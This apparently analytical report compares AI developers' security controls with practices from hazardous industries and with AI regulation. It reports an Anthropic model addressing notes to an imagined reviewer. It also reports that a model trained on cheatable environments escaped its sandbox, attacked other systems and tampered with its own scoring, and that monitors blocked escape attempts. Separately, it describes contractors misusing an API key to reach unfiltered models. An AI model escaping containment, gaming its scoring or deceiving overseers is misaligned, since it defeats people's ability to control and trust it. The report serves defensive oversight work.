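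AI developers have tried to extend their security controls to partners through agreements. Anthropic has required third parties to match its own security for models covered by its 2025 standard, including access approval, audit logs and penetration testing. It now also has practices for outside cyber testers.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case from April 2026 in which a few contractors at companies that label training data exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets a program send requests to a model. They used the key to reach models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, which was running without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Nobody took weights or customer data.

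Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned about it from an outside tip. By NERC's standard, it could cut off a vendor quickly but could not see what the vendor's staff were doing. (This may or may not be the Mythos Preview incident that Bloomberg reported. The month and the two weeks of access match, but Bloomberg's source described an evaluator's login and not a key obtained through a flaw.)

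The open connection at Irregular was a similar weakness. Anthropic had strict rules for its own clusters but knew less about what its partners were running. It has acknowledged that its security work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Before the July incidents, it mostly reviewed a sample of the transcripts after the evaluations had run.

### Change control and Anthropic's training freeze

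US safety rules for hazardous chemicals require change control. A company must record the technical basis for a change, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who authorised it. By that standard, a key left in "program" is a temporary change that nobody reversed. NERC requires grid operators to authorise changes to the recorded configuration of important systems and then check that security controls still work. For the most critical systems, operators must also look for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days.

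Anthropic's training environments are the best-documented example from AI. Each environment sets the model a task and scores its attempts, and training changes the model to earn higher scores. Each environment is therefore a maintenance channel for changing the model's behaviour. A faulty one may reward cheating, and the model may then learn to cheat elsewhere.

In February 2026, Anthropic noticed Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" during tasks that had never mentioned one. Anthropic went back to an earlier checkpoint, discarding three days of training, and changed the environments that had caused the behavior.

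By spring, Anthropic's staff were producing environments faster than the company could check them. An automated system reviewed every environment, but a person had to decide what to do about each one it flagged, and a backlog was growing. Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning. It tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its thinking. It traced the problem to several misconfigurations and an accumulation of messy code.

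In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software and wrote a specification that every environment and reward must now meet. The people responsible for each environment used the time to test and repair it. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults including rewards for cheating, broken tasks and misconfigurations. Each flagged environment had to be fixed and recertified before it could be used in another training run.

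A freeze is the simplest form of change control. When a system changes every day, reviewers are always behind, and some of last week's approvals may no longer be valid. The freeze let them catch up. The recertification rule matters more in the long run, because repairs must go through the same check as new environments.

To find out what such faults can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments where models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it would tamper with its own scoring. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

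The experiment is fairly strong evidence that faulty environments can make a model dangerous. It is weaker evidence about the freeze because it does not measure how much harm the freeze prevented. The test model trained on a high concentration of bad environments, while an ordinary run would mix them with many good ones. Anthropic only suspects that its quality control prevented more severe incidents.

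The new process also let some faults through when human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training too long. Anthropic thinks the remaining faults may have contributed to its models' behaviour in the incidents it disclosed in July. It is making warnings harder to dismiss.

As part of the wider security effort, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. This is a sensible way to run a temporary programme, because a team with only an end date can run out of time before it finishes the work.

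### Who may stop the work

In hazardous industries, companies often give ordinary workers the power to stop a job. Under California's unusually specific rules for oil refineries, any employee, including a contractor's, may refuse a task that could reasonably cause death or serious injury, and may recommend shutting down a process. The operator in charge of a unit may shut it down without waiting for a manager.

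OpenAI's on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June, and after its first shutdown Petro Rabigh restarted its plant without a security investigation. Both treated a warning as a reason to look into a problem rather than to keep the run or the plant stopped.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts reverses that default. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end an evaluation if the staff it alerts don't respond. Anthropic has given software more of this authority. It says that when the new monitor in its internal evaluations blocks an escape attempt, the monitor also ends the task and alerts a person.

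The evidence that stopping runs early works is limited but encouraging. In July, AISI stopped every run within an hour of its alert. Anthropic lost only three days of training when it returned to an earlier checkpoint in February, so stopping early can mean losing little work. Neither organisation has published how its new system performed in a later incident, or how often it stopped harmless work. Staff who see too many false alarms may start looking for reasons to dismiss alerts, as Anthropic's reviewers did.

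### What laws and official guidance require

Developers adopted most of these controls without a specific legal order. Public rules on AI security now exist, but they focus on weights, and most include little about the systems around them.

NIST is adapting SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to AI. In a draft outline in January, NIST (2026) proposed five volumes, including one for AI developers, and planned to publish drafts of the first two by the middle of the year. The project is now officially called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. On 20 October, NIST's page of that name still listed only a concept paper and the January outline. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, work on the controls for developers depends on resources.

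Some of the outline's advice fits the recent incidents well. It suggests giving each training pipeline and service its own identity, which would have ruled out the shared credentials on OpenAI's mirror. It also warns that a small configuration change can significantly alter a model's behaviour. But its detailed examples concern predictive AI, such as software that forecasts equipment failures or screens job applicants. It also assumes that data theft may matter less during development and training than after deployment, which is wrong for a frontier developer, whose most valuable asset may be an unreleased checkpoint.

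The EU's code of practice is more demanding. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety and security chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

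Companies that sign the chapter commit to adequate security across a model's whole life and must say which attackers they intend to stop. They must also report, for each model, how its protections meet this goal, how far they follow guidance such as RAND's, and why the company chose an alternative to any safeguard on the code's list (European Commission, 2025). The report must include any available outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the duties extend to physical security and insider risks. The listed safeguards include sandboxes that make it harder for a model to copy itself to outside systems, and checks for tampering with training data.

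California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security, so a developer with a weak plan could comply by describing it accurately. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was amended to bring it close to California's law and imposes a very similar duty.

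| Rule | Legal force | Evaluation systems | Fine-tuning services |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's control overlays | Guidance, still in draft | Controls for testing AI, but no volume on evaluation harnesses | First volume covers tuning of predictive AI only |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary route to compliance with a binding law | Sandboxes on the list of safeguards, and near misses can require an updated report | Weights covered, no separate rules for the service |
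| California's SB 53 | Binding | Covered only through unreleased weights and risks from internal use | Weights probably covered, no separate rules for the service |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Much the same as California | Much the same as California |

The reporting rules have similar gaps. California requires a report within 15 days of a critical safety incident and New York within 72 hours, but in California theft of weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's July incident would probably not have met the injury threshold, and lawyers could argue about whether it met the deception test. The EU code covers more, since it requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving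 a model within five days. But it requires the full security report only when a model goes on the market, so a research model that never leaves the company may not get one.

### What the controls cost

The most visible loss is researchers' time. Anthropic lost about a month of changes to its training environments in the spring. After the July incidents, it paused the higher-risk environments for several more weeks, and some were still closed at the end of August. Its product teams stopped developing most new features while their engineers worked on security. Anthropic has not estimated how much money or progress it lost. Some of the time would have been lost anyway, because a training run on broken tasks wastes computing power and may have to be repeated.

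Routine controls take less effort once they are in place. Anthropic said that its signed code changes and extra reviews had not significantly slowed its engineers, partly because Claude helps to review routine changes. Using a model for review carries its own risk, because a model that misses one harmful change will probably miss similar ones.

Some government practices would burden AI companies far more. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group working towards RAND's highest security level, argued that several of them would not suit AI companies. Security clearances take too long, and many of the companies' technical staff are not US citizens. Dividing information as strictly as US intelligence programmes do would have "prohibitive productivity costs". Thiergart wanted the industry to adapt government methods where it could and invent new ones where it had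 to. The objection to clearances seems right, but compartmentalisation is harder to set aside because it is the main protection RAND proposes for algorithmic insights.

The new practices may hinder outside testing more than research. Anthropic uses outside partners because they offer a wider range of test environments than it could build, and because their assessments are independent. Under these practices, a small testing group needs a hardened sandbox, live monitoring and enough staff to supervise escape attempts before the real test begins. A university team may not be able to afford this.

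The developer could lend an outside testing team a secure environment. This would control access to the model, but the team would then depend on the company it was assessing for its tools, its logs and perhaps its understanding of what happened. A shared, publicly funded and independently run test facility would avoid this conflict of interest, but holding many developers' models in one place would make it an attractive target.

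Blocking outbound traffic and giving staff the authority to stop a run seem like small burdens compared with the harm they might prevent. The case for stricter limits on outside testers is less clear, because without these testers the public would have to rely almost entirely on what developers report about themselves.

### Grading the controls

In the table below, a control is graded strong if it passes all three tests, moderate if it passes two and partly passes the third, and weak otherwise. The grades measure how well the evidence supports carrying a control over from other sectors to AI, so a weak grade does not mean that a company should drop the control.

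| Control | Same failure? | Documented adoption? | Evidence that it works? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound traffic blocked by default | Yes, intruders crossed a weak point in the boundary | Yes, Anthropic, with OpenAI's changes under way | Yes, SolarWinds servers and a blocked connection at OpenAI | Strong |
| Change control | Yes, faults built up without review | Yes, Anthropic | Partly, from Anthropic's own experiment | Moderate |
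| Authority to stop work | Yes, work went on after a warning | Yes, OpenAI and Anthropic | Partly, AISI's quick stop, but no results from the new rules | Moderate |
| Physical key | Yes, remote intruders used stolen credentials | Yes, Anthropic | Partly, TRITON's key switch and Google's phishing record | Moderate |
| Signed software and provenance | Yes, attackers replaced genuine files | Yes, Anthropic | Partly, it would have exposed Havex | Moderate |
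| Second person's approval | Yes, one account could act alone | Yes, Anthropic | No public case | Weak |
| Limits on vendor access | Yes, outsiders had more access than they needed | Partly, with gaps at some partners | Partly, Anthropic cut access quickly but noticed late | Weak |
| Model signing | Partly, it detects altered files but not bad training | Partly, Google helped to develop a tool | No public case | Weak |
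| Outbound rate limits | No close industrial equivalent | Yes, Anthropic | Arithmetic, but no public test | Not a transfer |
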